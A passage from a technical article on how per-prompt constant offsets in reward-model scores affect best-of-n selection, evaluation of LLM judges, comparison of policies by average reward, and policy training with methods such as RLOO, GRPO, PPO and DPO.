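where $\kappa$ is the 99th percentile of the scores for that prompt. The rate depends only on a within-prompt difference, so it is offset-invariant. The system has to estimate $\kappa$ from the responses drawn so far, which it does by exponentiating the scores and fitting an exponential distribution to the upper half. An offset multiplies all the exponentiated scores by $e^{f(x)}$, so the estimate of $\kappa$ moves by exactly $f(x)$ and the rule remains invariant.

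In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, the method needed 15 to 35 percent fewer responses than ordinary best-of-n to reach the same average acceptance rate, for target rates of 0.75 or more. The tests did not include a fixed score threshold, so they show that a rule unaffected by per-prompt constants can work well, but not how much worse a fixed threshold would do.

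Jacobson and colleagues replace each score with the probability $u$ that a fresh response to the same prompt would score lower. The expected gain from $N$ more responses is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

One more response raises the rank of the best so far by $(1-u)^2/2$ on average, where $u$ is the fraction of the language model's responses that the best so far beats. If another draw is worthwhile only when this expected gain exceeds 0.02, the system should stop once the best so far beats 80 percent of what the model would produce. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change this rule, because the rule uses only ranks within the prompt. But ranks don't show how much better one response is than another, so a prompt whose responses are nearly equal in quality gets as many draws on average as one whose responses differ greatly, if the system knows the ranks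 exactly and requires the same minimum gain for every draw.

Their full method draws at most two batches and is less likely to draw the second when the first was slow. In simulations with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, it matched best-of-40 with 10.1 percent fewer responses when waiting time was not penalized. With exact ranks, the saving would have been 25.0 percent, so estimating a response's rank from a small batch lost most of the possible saving.

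Expected-gain rules can lose their invariance if they estimate the distribution of scores from other prompts. Jacobson and colleagues describe two related methods: BEACON, which starts from a prior distribution over a prompt's rewards, and LAND, which fits reward distributions on calibration prompts. Suppose such a rule starts with a distribution of scores between 0 and 2, and the first response to B is b3. Under the original model, b3 scores −1.0, and another draw looks well worthwhile. Under the shifted model, it scores 3.0 and looks exceptional, so the system stops with the worst answer before further draws can correct the mistake. A prior with no information about the level of a prompt's scores would avoid this.

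A fixed threshold can still make sense for models that score correctness in mathematics or coding. Jacobson and colleagues treat these models' rewards as comparable across prompts. If the score is a well-calibrated probability of being correct, a threshold of 90 percent requires the same probability of being correct for every question.

### Candidates scored under different prompts

Per-prompt offsets can also change the best-of-n choice when the reward model scores candidates for the same user under different prompts. A system might reword the user's question, try several system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) or shorten the conversation history, and then score each response together with the text that produced it. Everything before the response is part of the prompt, so each version has its own offset. If B were a rewording of A, best-of-n would select a1 under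 the original model and b1 under the shifted model.

Trained networks treat similar texts similarly, so the risk from offsets depends on how much the prompts differ. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the same responses under three paraphrases of each prompt, and the paraphrases accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of the variance in scores for seven reward models. Scores typically moved by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which could still change the winner when the best candidates are close. Removing everything before the user's last message had a much larger effect, moving the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models they tested. Part of this movement presumably reflects how well the response fits the shortened conversation rather than offsets.

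Candidates generated from rewritten prompts can be compared if they are all scored under one fixed prompt, normally the user's actual message with the actual system prompt and history. The rewritten prompts then only add variety to the candidates. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, takes this approach. Some of its wrong answers came from slightly altered questions and others from a system prompt that asked for subtle factual errors, but it groups all the answers under the original question.

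Some candidate responses don't share a prompt. If one branch of a conversation begins with a clarifying question and another answers at once, their histories will differ by the final turn. The branches still share the user's first message, so a reward model could score each whole branch as a response to it. The scores would then have a common offset, but they would be reliable only if the model had learned to judge whole conversations. The same difficulty arises in multi-turn training.

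### Testing a scorer

Offsets don't affect pairwise accuracy or the results of newer tests with more candidates per prompt. The benchmark by Malik and colleagues has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The sixth area has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the margin between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. Both criteria use only differences between scores for the same prompt, and changing the unit of the scores doesn't affect either.

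The benchmark therefore suits developers who want to use best-of-n. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on it correlated strongly with best-of-n results on other tasks. The benchmark provides no evidence about pooled selection, which compares scores across different prompts.

Adding a separate constant for each prompt can change the correlation between scores and human ratings when responses to different prompts are pooled. Suppose raters give the responses to each prompt 3, 2 and 1 on a five-point scale. Over all six responses, the correlation is 0.95 for the original model and 0.49 for the shifted one. If the raters instead give the responses to prompt B 5, 4 and 3, the correlation is 0.39 for the original model and 0.98 for the shifted one. In both cases, both models correctly order every pair of responses to the same prompt, so best-of-n selects the same responses with either model.

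### High correlation, poor choices

A scorer can also have a fairly good pooled correlation with quality but choose badly among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026) studied this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Each prompt had four responses of broadly similar quality, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from a larger Llama model. Landesberg measured quality using reference scores between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

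GPT-5 was prompted to score each response from 0 to 100. Because it was a language-model judge, not a Bradley-Terry reward model, its average score for a prompt is not a constant that comparison training leaves undetermined. Adding the same constant to the scores of all four responses would still not change the choice among them.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference over all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. To measure how useful the choices were, Landesberg calculated

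$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}},$$

with each quality averaged over prompts. The judge recovered 21.0 percent of the possible gain. It picked the best response for 31.6 percent of prompts, when random choice would manage 25 percent.

Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference. The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts. The within-prompt correlation has a weight of $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$, or 0.22, so it contributes only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts received better answers on average. Subtracting each prompt's mean from the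 judge's scores would lower the pooled correlation to about 0.12 without changing which response the judge picks for any prompt.

The judge chose poorly because it ranked responses to the same prompt weakly and often gave them equal scores. Prompt-level variation made it look better at this task than it was, but did not cause the poor choices. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5 percent of pairs. For 99 percent of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the final choice was left to chance. When two scores differed, the judge agreed with the reference about which response was better 67.6 percent of the time. Counting ties as coin flips reduces this to 55.2 percent.

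Landesberg then had GPT-5 directly compare the two responses in each of 7,000 pairs, including 500 easy ones. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Direct comparison was right in 78.5 percent of the 3,662 pairs where the judge's separate scores had tied but the reference favoured one response.

Breaking ties without a direct comparison helped much less. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. The direct comparisons therefore probably did more than break ties. But when the judge compared every pair among four responses, recovery was lower than with separate scores (12.3 versus 26.2 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6 versus 79.8 percent for GPT-5 on 40).

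In another check, rounding the scores to 20 levels barely changed recovery. The original scores already had only about 20 levels, so rounding could hardly have made a difference, though Landesberg takes the result as evidence that coarse scoring is not the whole explanation.

Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
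|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. Ranking the judges by pooled correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Pooled correlation can therefore be a reasonable guide to ranking judges that score the same responses against the same reference, but the order is not guaranteed to match the one by recovery.

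Comparing pooled correlations between datasets is less safe. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong, where differences between prompts accounted for only 30 percent of the variance in the reference. The pooled correlation was 0.38, lower than in the main study, but recovery was higher, at 30 percent. In a pilot with four new responses from one language model to each of 24 prompts, the pooled correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2 percent, but these are rough estimates because the sample was small.

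## Comparing policies by average reward

Choosing a response requires only an order within one prompt. Choosing between two policies means combining scores from many prompts, and developers usually do this by comparing mean scores. Suppose prompt $x$ makes up a share $w_1(x)$ of the evaluation of policy 1 and a share $w_2(x)$ of the evaluation of policy 2, and let $\bar r_i(x)$ be policy $i$'s average score on $x$. Policy 1's lead is

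$$L = \sum_x w_1(x)\,\bar r_1(x) - \sum_x w_2(x)\,\bar r_2(x).$$

An offset adds $f(x)$ to both averages for prompt $x$, so it changes the lead by

$$\sum_x \big(w_1(x) - w_2(x)\big) f(x).$$

If both policies answer the same prompts in the same proportions, every term is zero, so the lead stays the same by the zero-sum rule. In the earlier example, policy P (a1 and b2) averages 1.25 under the original model and 3.25 under the shifted one. Policy Q (a2 and b1) averages 1.40 and 3.40, so it leads by 0.15 under both.

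Suppose the developer scores P only on A and Q only on B. P leads by 2.0 to 1.8 under the original model, but Q leads by 5.8 to 2.0 under the shifted one. If the developer swaps the prompts, Q leads by 1.0 to 0.5 under the original model, and P leads by 4.5 to 1.0 under the shifted one.

A small difference in the prompt mix can reverse the ranking. If 50 percent of P's prompts are A and 60 percent of Q's are, Q leads by 0.07 under the original model and trails by 0.33 under the shifted one. The offsets can change the lead by at most their range times the share of one policy's prompts that would have to be replaced to match the other's mix. Here the limit is 4 times 0.1, or 0.4, which equals the actual change.

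Using the same prompt weights for both policies removes the offsets, but the developer still has to decide which weights best represent the intended use. P is better by 1.0 on A, and Q is better by 1.3 on B, so P would lead overall if A made up more than about 57 percent of the prompts. The result is the same under both reward models.

The constants cancel only if the same reward model scores both policies. If a developer scored P with the original model, then updated it to the shifted one before scoring Q, Q's lead would be 2.15 instead of 0.15. As with best-of-n, the developer should score all the responses under the same system prompt, even if each policy has its own.

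### Paired and unpaired errors

If two policies are scored on separate random samples of prompts from the same source, the measured difference in average reward is still correct on average, but it is noisier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams, where a score of 60 percent on last year's exam may be higher than 50 percent on this year's only because last year's questions were easier.

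Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for both designs. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two policies' scores on a random prompt. With $n$ separate prompts for each policy, the variance of the lead is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1) + \mathrm{Var}(s_2)}{n},$$

and with $n$ shared prompts it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1) + \mathrm{Var}(s_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1,s_2)}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1 - s_2)}{n}.$$

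The offset appears in both $s_1$ and $s_2$, so it cancels in $s_1 - s_2$ and does not affect the paired error.

Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 3, the difference between the two policies' scores on a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 400 prompts. The paired standard error is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. With two disjoint sets of 400, the offsets alone contribute

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{400} + \frac{3^2}{400}} \approx 0.21.$$

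A lead of 0.15 is three standard errors in the paired design and less than one in the unpaired design. In the unpaired design, each policy would need 7,200 prompts to bring the offsets' contribution to the standard error down to 0.05.

Pairing usually helps less when scores only record whether an answer is right. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The gap between two models must be 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level without pairing, and 8 points with it. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score can't exceed 0.5, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't limit the spread of the offsets.

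Sampling more responses per prompt reduces a different part of the error, the noise from which responses the policies happened to produce. If this noise accounts for three quarters of the variance in the per-prompt difference, sampling four responses per prompt from each policy would lower the paired standard error from 0.05 to 0.033. Wang found that this noise typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons, so the extra responses are often worth sampling. With disjoint prompt sets, they do not reduce the 0.21, because all the responses to a prompt share its offset.

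Related prompts further increase the unpaired error. Miller reports that the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, tripled after a correction for this grouping. If each set of 400 prompts covered 40 topics with ten prompts each, and all prompts on a topic had the same offset, the offsets would contribute 0.67 to the standard error of an unpaired comparison and nothing to that of a paired one.

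Live tests usually assign users to policies at random, so the two policies receive different prompts. The developer can recover much of the benefit of pairing by also having a fixed third policy answer every prompt, then subtracting its average score on each prompt from the tested policy's score. If this baseline estimates the offsets with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5, the offsets' contribution falls from 0.21 to 0.035.

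Random assignment still matters. With prompts from one source, an unpaired confidence interval is wide but valid, because the variance of the scores already includes the offsets. If one policy serves lawyers and the other schoolchildren, the average offsets may differ, and more prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A baseline would also remove these offsets, but the developer would then be comparing one policy's lead over it on legal questions with the other's lead on homework.

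### Missing responses

Policies sometimes refuse to answer, time out or return text that the scorer can't process. A script that averages whatever scores exist then uses different prompts for different policies. If a share $m$ of the prompts drops out for policy 1 only, the offsets change its lead by

$$m\,\big(\bar f_{\text{kept}} - \bar f_{\text{dropped}}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the prompts that policy 1 keeps and those it loses.

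Suppose P times out on B. Its average is now its score on A, 2.0 under both models, so P leads Q by 0.6 under the original model and trails by 1.4 under the shifted model. The effect can matter in large evaluations too. If a policy refuses 5 percent of prompts, and the offsets of those prompts are 3 points lower than the rest, refusing raises its average by 0.15, three times the paired standard error in the earlier example.

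Scores are often not missing at random. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested language-model judges on 1,200 responses from an AI dental hygiene coach. One judge left out at least one score for 53 of the responses, and another judge's missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts. Averages over complete cases therefore described only the responses that every judge scored in full.

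*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) points out that simple averages are unbiased only if every system is tested on every item or if the missing scores are unrelated to item difficulty. Otherwise, systems tested on easier items look too good. A prompt with a high offset has the same effect on average reward as an easy item, even if the answers to that prompt are no better.

Dropping the prompt for every policy makes the constants cancel again. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do something similar when they select responses by the scores of two commercial judges. They remove the whole prompt if one candidate has no usable score, which eliminated two prompts from HelpSteer, a set of responses with human ratings. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text retrieval, is stricter and ranks only models with results for the entire task set.

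The average over the remaining prompts may overstate the quality of a policy that often fails. *IBIB* (2026), which measures AI systems for business use, compared a ranking that counted failures with one that removed them and used only accuracy. In the second ranking, the order changed materially, and two models moved above systems that were much more reliable on the first attempt. A developer who drops shared prompts should therefore report the failure rate alongside the mean.

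Entering a score of 0 for each failure keeps the prompt in the average but makes the penalty depend on the offset. For prompt B, 0 lies between b2 and b3 under the original model but 3 points below the worst answer under the shifted model. A refusal is a response, so the developer can score it like any other. For a time-out, the developer could enter a score 1 point below the worst response to the same prompt. Both methods are offset-invariant, though the choice of 1 point is a judgement about how bad a time-out is.

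Another approach is to fit each score as the sum of a policy effect and a prompt effect. The prompt effect absorbs the offset, so the estimated gaps between policies don't change, as long as shared prompts connect all the policies. But this model assumes that one policy leads another by the same amount on every prompt. If Q's score on B were missing, the fit would give P its lead of 1.0 from A on every prompt, although Q is better on B.

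### Training curves

Developers often plot a policy's mean reward over the course of training. If the prompt mix changes, the mean can change even when the policy doesn't. Suppose a policy always gives the best response, and B's share of the prompts rises from 50 to 60 percent. The mean falls from 1.90 to 1.88 under the original reward model but rises from 3.90 to 4.28 under the shifted one, which looks like progress.

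Keeping the prompt mix fixed removes the drift but not the noise. If each point on the curve is the mean over 64 fresh random prompts, offsets with a standard deviation of 3 typically move it by about 0.38. This could hide a real improvement of 0.1 or 0.2 between neighbouring points.

Scoring every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts solves both problems, provided the reward model doesn't change. Wang warns that the resulting curve can still look more certain than it is, because it doesn't show how much the scores depend on which prompts were chosen. In one example, one training run scored higher than another at every step on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When Wang repeatedly resampled the tasks, the paired lead was only 1.7 standard errors above zero. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

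### Summaries other than the mean

When both policies are scored on the same prompts, the per-prompt constants don't change the difference in mean reward, but they can change some other summaries of the scores. The table compares P and Q on both prompts.

| Summary | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Q leads, 1.40 to 1.25 | Q leads, 3.40 to 3.25 |
| Prompts won | One each | One each |
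| Score on the worst prompt | Q leads, 1.0 to 0.5 | P leads, 2.0 to 1.0 |
| Share of responses above 1.5 | 50% each | P leads, 100% to 50% |
| Percentage gain of Q over P | 12% | 5% |

The worst-prompt score depends on which prompt has the lowest scores, and adding 4 to B's scores changes which prompt that is for P. Adding a constant to one prompt's scores can also change the share above a bar by moving some of them across it. Percentage gains depend on the constant even when it is the same for every prompt. For example, subtracting 1.25 from every score would make P's mean zero and leave the percentage undefined.

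The median can differ from the mean only when there are at least three prompts. Suppose we add a prompt C on which P scores 0.8 and Q scores 1.2. Under the original model, P's scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.8, so its median is 0.8, below Q's median of 1.2. Under the shifted model, P's median rises to 2.0 while Q's stays at 1.2, so P now has the higher median.

Subtracting Q's score from P's on each prompt before taking the median avoids this. P's leads over Q are 1.0, −1.3 and −0.4 under both models, so the median lead is −0.4. The developer can repair the worst-case rule in a similar way, by replacing each policy's lowest score with its largest shortfall from the best response to the same prompt. On A and B, this shortfall is 1.3 for P and 1.0 for Q under either model, so Q is better.

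A standardised effect depends on the offsets if the lead is divided by the standard deviation of all scores, but not if it is divided by the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences.

Per-prompt win rates are also invariant. A developer draws a prompt, takes one response from each policy and records which is better. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines a version that averages preference probabilities:

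$$W = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_1,\; y_2 \sim \pi_2}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big].$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, P beats Q with probability 0.73 on A and 0.21 on B, so P's win rate is 47 percent. Preference data can also identify $W$ without the Bradley-Terry model, if they cover the relevant pairs of responses.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only way of evaluating a policy that rests on preference data alone. It connects win rate to average reward through a fixed reference response $y_0$ to each prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

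$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1-P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_0)].$$

The first term measures how strongly annotators would prefer the policy's responses to the reference. The second term contains the offsets and is the same for every policy evaluated on the same prompts, so it cancels when a developer compares two policies.

Counting wins ignores how large each win is, so P and Q tie on A and B. It can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three policies rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on one prompt; Y, Z, X on a second; and Z, X, Y on a third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two of the three prompts.

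A theorem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individuals' interests into one ranking, explains why the mean does so well here. In this setting, the prompts are the individuals, the policies are the options, and a policy's average score on a prompt is that individual's utility. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, require the ranking to stay the same when each individual's utilities shift by a separate constant and all utilities are multiplied by the same positive number. They add three axioms: the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities of those two, an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher, and individuals' names don't matter. With three or more options, the only rule that satisfies all these conditions is to rank options by the sum of utilities. Leximin, which compares the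 worst-off individuals first and moves to the next worst-off if they tie, needs utility levels that are comparable between individuals, so separate constants can change its ranking. If every individual also had a separate scale, the first two axioms would allow only dictatorship, in which a single prompt determines the ranking. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the assumption of a common scale without comparable levels "somewhat arbitrary", but the assumption closely matches what within-prompt comparisons provide. The other invariant rules above each break one of the theorem's conditions, because the largest shortfall can depend on a third policy and win rates can form a cycle instead of a ranking.

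### Two checks on released reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much the prompt mix matters. They had five small language models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, answer 356 single-turn prompts. They formed four overlapping subsets of the prompts: the longer ones, the shorter ones and two groups of topics. They then randomly assigned a subset to each policy, twenty times over, excluding assignments that gave all five the same subset. For each assignment, they compared the policies' ranking by raw mean score with the same reward model's ranking on all the prompts.

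For four of the twelve reward models, the ranking didn't differ in any of the 20 assignments. It differed in one assignment for another model, and in 7 to 12 for the other seven. A developer therefore can't assume that a ranking is stable across prompt mixes, even if it was stable with another reward model.

Offsets may not explain all of these changes. A policy may really be better on short prompts than on long ones, and smaller subsets add sampling noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried centering, which subtracts from each score the mean score of a set of responses to the same prompt. They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement with a larger language-model judge that had compared the policies on all the prompts. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and falls to 0.8 if one of the ten pairs of policies is reversed. Centering raised tau by at most 0.10, and every confidence interval included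 zero. The experiment shows that unequal coverage can change a ranking, but not that removing offsets would correct it.

For the second check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the same 356 prompts at the median prompt length and scored responses that human raters had already graded. All seventeen scorers, mostly reward models with a few language-model judges, gave lower average scores on the longer half. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and its confidence interval excluded zero for fifteen of the seventeen. Human ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations lower on the longer half, with a confidence interval from 0.19 lower to 0.08 higher.

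The human data don't rule out a modest drop in quality on longer prompts, but for ten of the seventeen scorers, the gap was larger than the human one by more than sampling error would explain. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the responses to longer prompts still scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.56 standard deviations, so features of the responses probably account for part of the gap.

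For the scorer with the largest gap, a policy evaluated on a prompt set with 70 percent long prompts would score about 0.08 standard deviations lower than an equally good policy evaluated on a set with 50 percent.

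## Training a policy on reward scores

Most training on reward scores aims to raise a policy's average score while a penalty keeps it close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

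The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities to responses to a prompt, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of points of reward subtracted per unit of divergence.

An offset adds the average of $f(x)$ to $J$ for every policy, because the penalty doesn't involve the scores, so the order of policies under $J$ stays the same. But training algorithms only approximate this objective, and with some of them the offsets affect training.

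### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, both terms of the objective fit under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

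The objective for the prompt then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

An offset multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the optimal policy doesn't change. The value of the objective, $\beta\log Z(x)$, rises by $f(x)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy gives b1, b2 and b3 equally often. The optimal policy gives them with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 under both the original and the shifted reward model, but the objective for B is 0.99 under the original and 4.99 under the shifted one.

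*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, proves this equivalence and builds a training method on it. Among all the reward functions that differ only by offsets, exactly one has the form

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The method, DPO, puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds that the rewards implied by a class of policies only need to include the true reward plus some offset, not the true reward itself, since the offset version gives the right preference probabilities.

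DPO's choice of offset is only a convention. In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities for A's responses too, it gives a1 a score of 0.69 and b1 a score of 0.81. The original model scored a1 higher, at 2.0 to b1's 1.8. The order changed because DPO's offset depends on how the reference policy's responses score on each prompt, so the new order is not evidence that b1 is the better answer.

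The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states this condition, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) notes that such assumptions often fail in practice. The invariance of $J$ doesn't depend on them. If a network can represent only some policies, an offset adds the same amount to the objective for each of them, so it doesn't change which one is best.

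### Noise in the gradient

Algorithms that maximise $J$ usually sample responses from the policy and follow the policy gradient,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Each sampled response becomes more likely in proportion to its score. An offset contributes

$$f(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = f(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x) = f(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

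to the average. It doesn't contribute zero to each sample. If the system happens to draw b3, the original model's score of −1.0 makes this worst answer less likely, while the shifted model's score of 3.0 makes it more likely. Draws of b1 and b2 undo the mistake, but only on average.

The variance shows how much this costs. Write $g$ for one component of $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The variance of a single-sample estimate is

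$$\mathrm{Var}(r g) + 2f\,\mathbb{E}[r g^2] + f^2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2],$$

so a large offset of either sign makes training noisier, although a small offset of the right sign can make it less noisy. Suppose the policy gives B's three responses equally often and has one adjustable logit (an unnormalised log-probability) for each. The average gradient for b1's logit is 0.46 under both reward models. The standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 0.56 under the original model and 2.42 under the shifted one, so the shifted model needs about 18 times as many samples for the same precision.

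The noise can also slow training. Many developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Noisier gradients increase that estimate, which shrinks the useful part of each step.

### Baselines, scaling and clipping

Developers usually fix this by subtracting a baseline from each score. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response can remove most of the noise without changing the average gradient, for the same reason that an offset doesn't change it.

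REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each score the mean of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Before that division, the two differ only by a constant factor, since

$$r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

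If the group consists of b1, b2 and b3, RLOO gives them training signals of 2.05, 0.10 and −2.15 under both reward models. Both methods cancel the offset exactly in every batch.

Subtracting the mean of a batch with many prompts removes only the average offset. Suppose a batch contains one response to each of two prompts, a1 for A and b3 for B. Under the original model, the batch mean is 0.5, so a1 gets 1.5 and b3 gets −1.5. Under the shifted model, the mean is 2.5, so a1 gets −0.5 and b3 gets 0.5. The update from the shifted scores makes the best answer to A less likely and the worst answer to B more likely, although the average update over many batches is still right.

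Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch does more lasting damage. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and the offsets have a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of the batch is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or 3.16, so the differences between responses to one prompt shrink to 32 percent of their size. If the developer has already subtracted the KL penalty from the scores, the penalty shrinks too, and the main effect is a smaller step. If the penalty enters the loss separately, its relative weight rises, because

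$$\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta s\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The optimal policy is then the one for a coefficient of $\beta s$. With $\beta = 1$ and $s = 3.16$, the optimal probability of b1 falls from 0.75 to 0.48. A fixed divisor has the same effect if the developer computed it from scores pooled over prompts. The developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's mean first and then dividing by the standard deviation of the resulting scores, which also preserves the relative sizes of gaps on different prompts.

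Clipping can erase the training signal. If the developer limits scores to the range from −3 to 3, the original model's scores don't change, but the shifted model's scores for B's three responses all become 3, so the policy can't learn which response is better. Subtracting the prompt's mean before clipping avoids this because it removes the added constant.

| Step | Update from the responses drawn | Average update |
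|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Changes | Same |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | Same | Same |
| Group mean and group standard deviation (GRPO) | Same | Same |
| Batch-wide mean | Changes | Same |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | Changes | Changes |
| Clipping of raw scores | Changes | Changes |
| Learned value function | Changes until the network has learned the offset | Can change until then |

Offsets can also matter when a developer combines several reward models. Averaging their scores is harmless, because the average of several offsets is also an offset. A cautious developer might instead use the lowest score that any model gives, so that the policy can't exploit one model's mistakes. Suppose a second model scores b1, b2 and b3 at 1.0, 1.2 and 0.0. When it is combined with the original model, b1 has the highest minimum, at 1.0. When it is combined with the shifted model, the second model's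 scores are always the lowest, so b2 has the highest minimum, at 1.2. Subtracting each model's mean score for the prompt before taking the minimum removes this dependence on offsets.

### PPO and the value function

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the default algorithm for this kind of training, uses a second network as its baseline, a value function $V$ that learns to predict the score the policy will receive. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that PPO is therefore a poor match for reward models trained on comparisons. They prove that adding a separate constant to each prompt's scores can change PPO's policy updates when $V$ starts out the same with and without the constants.

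Their argument is easiest to follow for a response of one token (the unit of text a language model produces at each step). PPO's training signal is then $r(x,y) - V(x)$. For the signals to agree under $r$ and $r+f$, the two value functions must differ by exactly $f(x)$, but they start out identical. If $V$ starts at zero, the first signal for b3 is −1.0 under the original model and 3.0 under the shifted one.

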